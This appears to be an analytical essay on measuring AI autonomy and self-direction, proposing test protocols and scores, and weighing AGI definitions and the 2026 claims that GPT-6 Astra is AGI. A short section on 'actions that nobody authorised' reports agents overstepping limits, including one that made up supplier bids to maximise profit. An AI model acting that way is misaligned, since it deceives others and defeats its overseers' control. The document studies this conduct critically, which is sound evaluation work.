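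In November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Designing an evaluation is closer to choosing one's own work than fixing a program is, because the model has to decide what is worth testing.

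Individual horizons are also less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated them to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR's human times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from each other, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon could then be anywhere from about two hours and 20 minutes to 12 hours.

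Equal multiples of the time horizon don't always represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

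The horizon may not carry over to ordinary work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data released by OpenAI and Google, that AI can handle only much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmarks suggest. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mostly use models as assistants and that the models have made few fully autonomous contributions so far. These reports don't contradict METR's measurements, because much real work lacks the clear goal and the way to check the answer that a benchmark task provides.

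A long horizon is some evidence of persistence, because a long task usually has many steps and the model has to recover from errors along the way. But the horizon is based on how long tasks take humans. A model may finish a 16-hour task in much less time and without interruption, so the result can't show whether it would still be pursuing the goal next week.

Completing a long task is very little evidence of self-direction, because someone else chose the task, wrote the instructions and decided what would count as finished. A model that could complete a year-long project on request might still never propose one. To test self-direction with METR's method, an assessor would have to give the model a situation instead of a task, and have judges decide whether it found the right thing to do.

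### Actions that nobody authorised

In 2026, laboratories' agents took sustained actions that nobody had authorised. "Passive until prompted" is therefore a bad description of an agent that someone has started. It may still be a fair description of an agent before then, since people had started the agents in these incidents and given them work.

An agent that acts without permission has not necessarily chosen its own goal. An agent that makes up bids from suppliers because it was instructed to maximise profit is persisting without restraint. It has chosen a forbidden method, but the goal belongs to the person who wrote the instructions. o3 came closer to choosing its own work when it abandoned fundraising for spreadsheets, though this was not very alarming. To test whether an agent is pursuing its assigned goal or one it chose itself, an assessor can put it in the same situation with a different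 goal or none at all. If the unauthorised behaviour disappears, it was probably a way of pursuing the assigned goal.

These actions are also evidence that an agent is poor at stopping when it should. A competent employee who finds a locked door blocking the quickest way to finish a job will usually turn back and ask. An employee who goes through the door shows some initiative but fails to recognise the limits of the job.

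### A protocol for the assessor

An assessor can combine the strengths of these trials by giving an agent an open brief, as in Project Vend, in a simulation that can run many times, as in Vending-Bench. A simulated shop is a convenient example. Before the first run, the assessor writes down:

1. The goal, such as keeping the shop open, solvent and honest with its customers
2. The length of the run, such as 30 simulated days
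3. The model, its tools, any limit on spending and the exact text of every recurring prompt
4. The help that people may give, and who decides when to give it

The recurring prompt should give only the time, since even telling the agent to continue its mission reminds it that it has one. Testing persistence with such reminders is also legitimate, but the assessor should report that the agent received them.

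The assessor records every intervention during the run. A single total would be misleading because different kinds of help are relevant to different claims. The table sorts some examples from the trials.

| Kind of help | Example | Claim that it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Physical work or supplies | Andon Labs staff restock the fridge | Autonomous operation |
| Technical repair | Village staff step in when an agent can't get past a fault | Autonomous operation |
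| Reminder | Andon Labs tells Luna to search its memory | Persistence |
| New assignment | Village staff set the next goal | Self-direction |
| Correction | An employee tells the agents that their onion contract is illegal | Sound judgement |

Testers should keep separate counts of the help an agent asks for and the help it gets because it missed a problem. A shop manager who calls an electrician is doing the job well, unless the owner had to point out that the lights were off.

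To score whether an agent starts work unprompted, the assessor plants problems that the brief doesn't mention, such as a failing fridge or a supplier that quietly raises its prices. In half the runs a message asks the agent to deal with the problem, and in the other half nobody mentions it. Suppose the agent solves 18 of 20 problems when told about them and 9 of 20 when not. It has the skill to solve most of them, and the gap of 45 percentage points shows how much it depends on someone else noticing them. The runs also need days when nothing requires attention, to catch an agent that invents work.

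To measure recovery, the assessor introduces setbacks, such as an overnight software restart, a late delivery, or a customer who insists that the shop has closed. The score is the share of setbacks after which the agent returns to useful work within a fixed time, without help. This test would have caught the agents that permanently stopped selling after a late delivery. Repeating some runs without the agent's notes would show how much its persistence depends on them.

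Testing whether an agent stops at the right time requires several situations, because an agent can stop too late, as when two agents chat all night, or too early, as when one closes a healthy business. Some jobs should have a clear end well before the spending limit. Others should become pointless halfway through, such as ordering decorations for a party that the customer has cancelled. The assessor should also include an instruction to halt and at least one obstacle that the agent has no permission to get around. If the score combined late and early stopping in a single number, a buyer wouldn't know which to expect.

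The assessor should report the three scores separately, as in a cognitive profile, because a combined score could make an agent that starts every task but never finishes one look moderately capable. The assessor should also publish the worst run, since a single run in which the shop closes may lose more money than several good months earn.

Five runs, the usual number in Vending-Bench, are too few for strong claims about reliability. If an agent succeeds in all five, its true success rate could still be as low as about 55%, by the usual 95% standard. Twenty successes in 20 runs would raise that lower limit to about 86%. A year-long run takes tens of millions of tokens, so an assessor with a small budget would learn more from many month-long runs than from a few year-long ones.

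Several well-educated adults should do the same job through the same interface, with the same notes and the same periods without prompting. One person got through 67 simulated days of Vending-Bench in five hours, so a 30-day version would be practical. Without human results, nobody could tell whether an agent that notices 9 of 20 problems falls short of the adult in the definition.

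## Deciding whether autonomy belongs in the definition

Some published definitions of AGI require autonomy, while others grade it on a separate scale, test the mental skills behind it, or leave it out and look at how well a system copes with new situations. They also use the word "autonomy" differently, sometimes to mean self-direction and sometimes to mean independent operation.

### Requiring autonomy

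Some early users of the term AGI expected such a system to manage itself. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Shane Legg came up with the term in 2001, without knowing of Gubrud's paper, for a book that Ben Goertzel later published. The book describes AGI systems as having "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", as well as the ability to solve many kinds of problem and learn to solve new ones.

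The best-known definition of this kind, in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system has to meet both conditions, so a model that wrote better contracts than any lawyer but needed a lawyer to approve each clause would presumably not qualify. But the Charter doesn't specify how long a system must work alone, how much supervision it may have, or whether it must choose its own work. People who accept the definition could therefore still disagree about whether a particular system is "highly autonomous".

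In *Levels of AGI*, Morris and colleagues credit the Charter with judging systems by what they do and offering a possible yardstick. They object that some abilities we associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no clear economic value. They also think the definition implies that a company must put the system to work, although a capable system might stay unused for legal or ethical reasons. The principles OpenAI published in April 2026 put less weight on AGI than the Charter does, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

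Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division, has proposed a more concrete test. Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (2023) describes how an AI would start with $100,000 and try to turn it into $1 million. It would have to think of a product, write a business plan, find a manufacturer and sell the product. The tester sets the goal and the AI decides almost everything else, so this is a reasonable test of self-direction.

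Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again* explains that Suleyman's test is for "artificial capable intelligence", meaning programs that can set goals and achieve complex tasks with little human help, and that he thinks the industry pays too much attention to AGI. He doesn't claim that a system that passes is AGI. In 2023 he expected an AI to pass within two years. *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026) reported that in January 2026 he still called it the next big milestone and specified that the AI must make the money legally.

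The pass mark is a poor way to compare an AI with a person. Growing a business tenfold in six months requires growth of about 47% a month, which very few well-educated adults could manage. Luck also matters a great deal. Someone who staked the whole $100,000 on a fair bet that paid ten times the stake would reach $1 million one time in ten, and a risky product launch can resemble such a bet. If 50 companies each ran the test once, a few might announce a pass they could not repeat. Morris and colleagues like using a long, realistic task but warn that a target of pure profit could lead an AI to pursue it in ways people don't want, as the vending machine agent did when it made up bids from its suppliers.

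### Grading autonomy on a separate scale

Morris and colleagues classify AI by how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers. A "Competent AGI", for instance, must do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. They classify autonomy separately, in six levels, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises as follows.

| Level | Role of the AI | Division of work |
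|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | A person does everything |
| 1 | Tool | A person controls the task and automates routine parts of it |
| 2 | Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when a person calls on it |
| 3 | Collaborator | The person and the AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals |
| 4 | Expert | The AI leads, while the person gives guidance or does parts of the work |
| 5 | Agent | The AI is fully autonomous |

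*Levels of AGI* rates ability and autonomy on separate scales because greater ability makes higher levels of autonomy possible without making them the right choice. A hospital might use a very capable system as a consultant because it wants a doctor to decide on every treatment. This fits the paper's wider principle that a system should count as AGI if it has shown the required abilities, whether or not anyone has deployed it.

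Separate scales also make it easier to revise one without changing the other. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised Morris and colleagues for dividing systems into only "narrow" and "general", and proposed five levels of generality instead. Adopting those five levels would not require any change to the autonomy levels.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to work without its user's involvement. Its five levels depend on the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.

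To show that ability and autonomy can vary separately, they imagine an agent whose model, tools and computer stay the same while its developers change what it is allowed to do. A user asks it to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. As an operator, the user plans the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarises reports. As a collaborator, the user edits the agent's plan and shares the work with it. As a consultant, the user comments on the agent's plan and findings but can't take over the work.

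Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it would be highly autonomous if it ran all day in the background unsupervised. The solar-powered weather station is a similar case. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) likewise sets a higher autonomy threshold for simpler systems, because someone has already made all their decisions. Its lowest level, for fixed automation, requires an autonomy score of at least 0.95 on scripted work, while the next level, for agents built on language models, requires only 0.5 on bounded tasks.

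These scales help a company decide how closely to supervise an agent, but they don't measure self-direction very well. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, so every agent on their scale is already working on something it was asked to do. An agent can show some self-direction even at their lowest level, where it may suggest something the user hadn't asked for but needs approval before doing it. Such an agent might notice the failing refrigerator in a shop and tell the owner, but it wouldn't have permission to call a repairman.

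### Testing the mental control behind it

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, published by Google DeepMind in March 2026, counts the skills needed for self-direction as part of general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Legg and Morris are co-authors, and the framework is meant to help measure progress towards AGI as *Levels of AGI* describes it.

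Executive functions include setting and maintaining goals, planning, suppressing habitual responses, switching between tasks and resolving conflicts between goals. Metacognition is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking, including knowing its limits, noticing its errors and changing its approach to correct them. Better error monitoring would have helped the programmer whose model carried out a bad change to some code and criticised it only afterwards.

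Two smaller entries are also relevant. Prospective memory is remembering to do something at the right moment, such as buying milk on reaching the shop. Shallice and Burgess thought their patients had lost something much like this. Stimulus-driven attention lets a person notice an unexpected change around them while doing something else. The AGI Score has no separate item for either, although personalization adherence comes close to prospective memory.

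To measure the faculties, evaluators would give a system many tasks that each test a specific ability and that vary in format and difficulty. Burnell and colleagues want the tasks to be private, so that no system can train on them, and they want an independent party to check the tasks and the results. Evaluators would then give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions and tools.

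The sample would represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high school in the US. This is a lower standard than "a well-educated adult" seems to imply. It is also easier to check than the AGI Score's standard of full mastery, because each result is the percentage of real people the system outperforms on that faculty.

Burnell and colleagues say that a system matches at least half of the sample if it beats the median on all ten faculties. Fewer than half of people would beat the median on all ten themselves, since people who are above it in one faculty may be below it in another. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would do so. If scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, the share would be one in 11. A system could therefore fall below the median on one faculty and still have a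 better profile than most people.

The framework separates what a system can do from what it tends to do (its propensities), such as its willingness to take risks. A chatbot that can set sensible goals would therefore not score lower for sitting idle. Burnell and colleagues also prefer to test the whole system with its built-in tools, so if a product came with a timer that started it every morning, the timer would count as part of the system.

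The main weakness is that few good tests exist yet. The entry for goal setting and maintenance is one sentence long and has no sample task, so evaluators could ask for another written plan and again fail to test self-direction. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* announced a competition to design tests for the five abilities with the largest gaps, including executive functions and metacognition.

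### Coping with something new

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns tasks it wasn't prepared for. Suppose two systems both learn to win an unfamiliar board game 90% of the time, one after 20 practice games and the other after 20,000. They would get the same score on a test of final skill, but Chollet would consider the faster learner much more intelligent. He designed the puzzles to be easy for people and hard to solve from memory.

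Michael Timothy Bennett also defines intelligence in terms of adaptation, and describes AGI as an "artificial scientist". The two definitions probably have different consequences for self-direction. A system can learn a new puzzle efficiently without having chosen to work on it. A good scientist also has to decide which questions are worth asking and when to give up on a hypothesis, so an artificial scientist seems to need self-direction. But the phrase could also describe a system that designs and runs experiments to answer its owners' questions. Anyone who uses Bennett's standard has to say which they mean.

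Defining AGI by the ability to adapt would exclude both passive systems and badly directed ones, since both fail when circumstances change and nobody gives them new instructions. But testing adaptation with a particular set of puzzles may measure only skill at that kind of puzzle. It is also a poor measure of whether a system has the knowledge of a well-educated adult, which most employers would care about.

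### A comparison of the definitions

J. E. Aguilera Briones compares these approaches in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, published in June 2026. He asks how well each definition would serve as a public standard, so that independent judges could decide whether a system meets it. He groups definitions into families by what they count as an achievement, picks one example of each family, and rates it high, partial or low on five criteria:

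1. Operationalizability: whether the definition leads to a test that a system could fail
2. Generality: whether it requires breadth across areas that nobody can choose after seeing the results
3. Explicitness on autonomy: whether it states that autonomy is required, excluded or graded
4. Reference standard: whether it specifies whom or what the system must match
5. Procedural stability: whether results stay comparable when someone revises the definition

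| Family and example | Test | Generality | Autonomy | Standard | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating humans at tasks (a composite of common claims) | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Replacing paid work (OpenAI's Charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of ability (*Levels of AGI*) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Psychometric (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
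| Learning efficiency (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

He refuses to add up the ratings. For each example, he also records who wrote the definition, who gains from its results, who certifies that it has been met and who may change the rules. He treats these as facts about institutions, not as evidence that a definition is wrong.

A definition can get a high rating on the autonomy criterion either by requiring autonomy in a way that judges can verify or by clearly saying that prompted performance is enough. The Charter gets only a partial rating because it names autonomy without stating a condition that anyone could check. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues also gets a partial rating, because it never says that a system needn't act on its own, although a reader can work this out from its tests. Adding a sentence such as "A system may wait for a tester to set every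 task" would fix this.

Two of the high ratings that Aguilera Briones gives the psychometric family seem generous. He rates its test highly because psychologists have standard procedures that different people can repeat, but Hendrycks and colleagues provide task descriptions and accept that careful graders may disagree. He rates its reference standard highly because researchers can compare the well-educated adult with population norms, but no group of adults has taken the full set of tests. He acknowledges the problem of measurement invariance.

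He chose the examples and assigned all the ratings himself, and says nobody has yet checked whether other judges would agree. He also points out that a definition can have other purposes. People who need an early warning of danger, for example, should accept more false alarms than people who need a fair public verdict. They might also reasonably give autonomy more weight, since a system that acts by itself can do harm before anyone notices.

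### A draft eleventh ability

Someone who agrees with the newsletter reader could add self-direction to the AGI Score as an eleventh ability. The new ability should not include persistence or autonomous operation, which are separate traits. Planning and card sorting should stay under on-the-spot reasoning, so that the same success doesn't count twice.

The tasks could have the AI run a simulated shop with open-ended instructions and prompts that give only the time. The parts would add up to 10 points, as they do for each existing ability.

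| Part | Points | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | 3 | Deal with problems that the brief doesn't mention |
| Choosing | 2 | Pick the most valuable of several jobs when there is no time for all of them |
| Switching | 2 | Divide time between jobs with no signal to change |
| Stopping | 3 | End jobs that are finished, pointless or outside the system's authority |

Stopping gets as many points as starting, so a system that never leaves anything alone can't earn more than 7.

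A system could do well at starting simply by treating everything as a problem. To prevent this, the tester can include harmless events, such as a regular customer arriving late, and calculate:

starting score = share of real problems dealt with − share of harmless events acted on

An agent that dealt with 18 of 20 real problems but also acted on 12 of 20 harmless events would score 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. A person who dealt with only 14 of the problems but acted on two of the harmless events would score 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60. The agent dealt with more problems, but most owners would rather employ the person.

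The human baseline should come from well-educated adults working under the same conditions as the system. Testing a second group, selected using the broader education requirement that Burnell and colleagues propose, would show how much the result depends on the sample.

The pass mark is harder to choose. If it were the median adult's score, half of the sample would fail each part. The newsletter reader complained that a passive system lacks something that functioning adults have, which suggests a lower mark, such as the score that nine out of ten adults reach. With a sample of 100 adults, the share of all such adults who reach that mark could be anywhere from about 84% to 95%. That is precise enough to identify a system that does nothing, but not to separate two systems that score close to the mark. A system would earn a part's points if its average over at least 20 runs reached the mark.

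With equal weights, each of the eleven abilities would be worth one eleventh of the total, or about 9.1%. GPT-5 has 57 of the 100 points now. If it scored nothing on self-direction, it would have 57 of 110, which is 51.8%. For any weight *w*, the calculation is:

new total = (1 − *w*) × old total + *w* × score on self-direction

The table shows some other weights. The last column is for a system with full marks on the ten present abilities.

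| Weight of self-direction | GPT-5, scoring nothing | GPT-5, with full marks | Ten perfect abilities, no self-direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (present score) | 57% | 57% | 100% |
| One eleventh | 52% | 61% | 91% |
| One fifth | 46% | 66% | 80% |
| One third | 38% | 71% | 67% |

The zero is an assumption, because nobody has given GPT-5 a test like this. A new ability with equal weight would lower GPT-5's total by about 5 points if it scored zero and raise it by about 4 if it got full marks. The addition would matter much more for a system near the top of the scale. A system with all ten abilities and no self-direction counts as AGI now, but wouldn't if self-direction had any weight.

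Fourati's average at *p* = 0.5, which penalises gaps, would fall from 49% to 41%, a bigger drop than in the ordinary average. The geometric mean also penalises gaps, but it would stay at zero.

Adding self-direction would weaken the definition's credibility. CHC theory has no broad ability by that name, and adding something that current systems may lack looks like the shifting of criteria that Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to stop. Aguilera Briones's criteria for generality and stability suggest a remedy. Hendrycks and colleagues could announce the change as a new version, apply it only to later systems, and continue to publish the old total next to the new one, so that GPT-5 would keep its score of 57%.

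### The case against including it

A system's autonomy depends partly on what people allow it to do. If a bank requires a clerk to approve every payment its agent makes, the agent is less autonomous than an identical one without this rule, but it is no less intelligent. If the definition required autonomy, one copy of a model could therefore qualify as AGI while an identical copy did not. A company could also avoid the label, and any regulation attached to it, by adding a human approval step.

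This is a good reason not to put permissions or unsupervised running time into a definition of cognitive ability. It applies to the Charter's "highly autonomous" and would apply to any requirement that AGI be able to sustain itself. Hendrycks and colleagues already treat AI that can sustain itself as a separate kind. The reason is a much weaker objection to the draft ability, since a simulation can give every system the same permissions. A system that may only make suggestions could also take most of the test. If it recommended repairing the refrigerator and left the window display alone, it would show that it can choose its work, whatever its owner lets it do next.

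The more serious worry is that a public score encourages companies to build whatever it rewards. Aguilera Briones cites research showing that organisations change their behaviour to suit rankings. Encouraging autonomy in this way is risky. Feng and colleagues note that harms from autonomous AI are harder to anticipate, that responsibility for them is harder to trace, and that some researchers think nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. If a system scored 91% and lacked only self-direction, a laboratory would have an obvious reason to train for it.

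Developers would still build more autonomous agents if the definition left autonomy out, because customers already pay for agents that need less supervision. Without a test, fewer people would know how far the developers had got. Measuring an ability also doesn't require approving of it. Burnell and colleagues include deception and persuasion in their list of social skills while noting that both could be harmful.

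Testers can reduce the danger in how they score and publish the results. The draft gives three points for stopping, and a stricter version could give any system that exceeds its authority a zero for the whole ability. Testers could also report self-direction beside the AGI Score without adding it in, as Morris and colleagues do with autonomy. Buyers and regulators would get the information they need, and no laboratory could raise its AGI Score by making its system more independent. Separate reporting seems the better choice at least until a group of adults has taken the test, because nobody yet knows what score a well-educated adult would get.

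## Judging a claim or a forecast of AGI

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and within days two prominent executives linked the model to the arrival of AGI. There is plenty of public evidence about what Astra can do, but it's hard to tell what either man meant by AGI.

*OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report of the press briefing before the launch, where OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in the company's contract with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". According to Information Age, he also said that people looking back in a couple of years might date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model.

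Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was blunter, writing on X a few days later, "AGI has arrived." According to the Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*, his post also mentioned the 100,000 or more Nvidia processors that OpenAI used to train Astra and another 400,000 that would come online next. This was his second such declaration in 2026, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. The first time, he cited the popularity of AI agents. Huang could be right, but his company profits from enthusiasm about AI, which is a good reason to look for evidence elsewhere.

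### Finding the definition

Huang gave no definition and no further evidence, according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026). Brockman came closer to a definition in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement. He said that what matters is whether a system can learn, including from its user, and adapt to what the user needs, but he didn't say how much or how quickly it must learn. He expected that Astra, the model before it or the one after it would "cross most people's AGI threshold". A survey could check that prediction, but it would measure how people use the term rather than what Astra can do.

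OpenAI's Charter requires AGI to outperform people at most valuable work, but the company didn't formally claim AGI in its launch materials for GPT-6 Astra, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Astra's published results wouldn't easily support that claim. It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate work with several steps, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks. Neither figure comes with a human score for comparison, so they don't settle whether Astra meets the Charter's definition.

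OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" while suggesting that it was "sort of" here or at least close. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that Astra had not achieved AGI on the public evidence, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. Her argument goes a little too far, because an assessor can still choose a published definition and apply it, even if others don't have to accept the verdict.

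Whether a system counts as AGI depends heavily on the definition. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, because mastering language let them attempt an open-ended range of tasks. He treats generality and skill as separate, so a system can be general and still bad at most things. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks today's systems don't qualify, because a truly intelligent one would learn better from far less text. Ben Goertzel, another early researcher, has used Astra and says it only does faster what he could do himself.

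The research firm Forrester classifies Astra as an early form of competent AGI because it can learn, collaborate and build tools, according to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* Forrester's analysts concede that its learning lasts only for a session and that its collaboration is unreliable. Some people therefore say AGI arrived years ago, while others say it has just arrived or is still to come, and they could disagree about this even if they agreed about everything Astra does.

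### One model, two scores

The result that OpenAI and the press cited most came from ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of François Chollet's puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the test puts a system into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The system has to explore, work out the rules and what counts as winning, and plan its moves.

The score depends on how many actions the system needs compared with people. ARC Prize set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among players who completed it, out of about 500 members of the public who took part. Because the baseline excludes people who failed the level, it is more demanding than an average player's performance. A typical person wouldn't necessarily score 100%, even though ARC Prize says that humans can solve all of the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our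 scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

In April 2026 Semafor reported that the best models were scoring below 1%, and that Chollet thought any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI. By September Astra scored far higher. Its exact score depended on the harness (the scaffold around the model) and on how much reasoning ARC Prize set it to use.

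| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. The provider's harness also keeps Astra's private reasoning from one move to the next and uses compaction, which replaces older parts of a long history with a summary.

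In July, OpenAI had described how these settings affected an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much.

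Both of Astra's scores are legitimate, but they measure different things. The standard harness tests every company's model under the same conditions, so it is better for comparing them. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness, with Sol's 7.8% from the standard one. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits making this mistake itself and gives the fair comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%.

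The higher score seems reasonable for judging whether Astra can learn a new game. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, the provider's harness supplies no knowledge of the games, and any developer can use the same settings. But learning depends on memory, so one could argue that the harness supplies part of what the test is meant to measure. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

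Neither score shows that Astra is AGI. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level with a harness that Nvidia built. If clearing the games were enough to count as AGI, Huang's engineers would have shown that a model from another company counts too.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. It says it is not claiming Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed goals and don't reflect how open-ended the real world is. On the AGI Score, solving unfamiliar puzzles would count mainly towards on-the-spot reasoning, which is only one of the ten abilities.

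### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September the AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal, published a wider review of the evidence, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The review found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold, so it compared Astra with tests and frameworks that researchers have proposed over many decades. It noted that none of these is generally accepted. They range from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, to a test of whether a machine can do ordinary jobs.

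According to Diario TI, the review concluded that the published evidence doesn't yet show that Astra is AGI. The review separates direct results for Astra from results for earlier models, estimates, and abilities for which it found no comparable evidence. For the imitation game, for example, it cites only evidence from earlier GPT models. This separation is useful because a missing test result doesn't mean that Astra failed the test.

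People can also easily credit one system with another's achievement. Within days of the two men's remarks, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model produced the proof, while Astra helped to formalise and verify it. Even if the proof is correct, it is stronger evidence of what OpenAI can build than of what Astra can do.

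One of the tests on the list, proposed by Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, consists of ten very different tasks. They said completing at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Unlike Brockman and Huang, they set a threshold before seeing the results. Marcus, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, referred to these tasks in his reply to Huang. According to Expansión, he wrote that declaring AGI without first defining it muddies the debate, and that Astra falls short of the conventional definitions.

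Even a long list of tests can't replace a definition. The AGI Society's list includes the Coffee Test, which asks a robot to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. If Astra failed, that would count against it under a definition that includes physical skill, but it wouldn't affect its AGI Score.

### Going through the ten abilities

In August 2026 the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present their definition still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. An assessor can't look up Astra's AGI Score there, but can sort the public evidence about Astra by ability. The figures below come from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, except the figure for false answers, which comes from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

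| Ability | Public evidence about Astra | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 96.0% on difficult science questions | Common sense, history, culture |
| Reading and writing | 96% to 100% at finding the right passage in very long texts | Most other parts, though GPT-5 had full marks |
| Mathematical ability | 97.6% on research-level problems | Most school topics, though GPT-5 had full marks |
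| On-the-spot reasoning | 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2, and the two scores on ARC-AGI-3 | Card sorting, theory of mind |
| Working memory | The same results on long texts | Dual n-back, long films |
| Long-term memory storage | None without external notes | Every part |
| Long-term memory retrieval | A 51% rate of false answers, down from 92% | Fluency of recall |
| Visual processing | 92.7% at finding items on a screen | Impossible events in videos, mental rotation |
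| Auditory processing | None in the announcement | Every part |
| Speed | Computer tasks in about 40 minutes, down from 75 | Reaction time, copying, comparison with people |

Astra's most impressive advances would hardly affect its AGI Score. For instance, mathematicians had shown that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are no more than 240 apart, and Astra helped lower that figure to 186. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a later model can't gain any points there. Because the scale stops at human mastery, a model can become far more useful to scientists without getting any closer to 100%.

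Brockman disagrees most clearly with the scoring rules about memory storage. In OpenAI's programming tool Codex, Astra can keep notes after its context window fills up and search what came before. Brockman told Stratechery that whether a system's memories are in its weights or on a scratchpad is a detail, as long as the system can learn and adapt. The AGI Score bans external tools in these tests, so Astra would get no credit for the notes.

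Retrieval shows why it helps to check what a figure measures. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 4.2% on an internal hallucination benchmark, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This benchmark appears to measure false claims about the model's own capabilities, since OpenAI also said in the announcement that Astra makes about a third as many of those. Artificial Analysis's figure is more relevant because it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the knowledge to give the right one. Astra's rate was 51%, so it would probably lose points for inventing facts.

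TNW also reports that the journalist Emily Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement and found that five figures had changed after publication. The 4.2% became 2% during the day and later went back to 4.2%. An assessor should therefore save a copy of any page they rely on. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, found that OpenAI hadn't published the number of questions in the benchmark behind the 4.2% figure.

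The evidence on working memory is mixed. Astra did better than its predecessor on OpenAI's test of finding passages in long texts, but Artificial Analysis found that it was worse at reasoning about long texts. Finding a passage is also a much narrower skill than holding information in mind and changing it.

There is almost no evidence about Astra's hearing. Astra improved from 0.19 to 0.84, on a scale where 1 is perfect, at reading printed scores of string quartets. But reading music doesn't require hearing it, so that result is evidence about vision.

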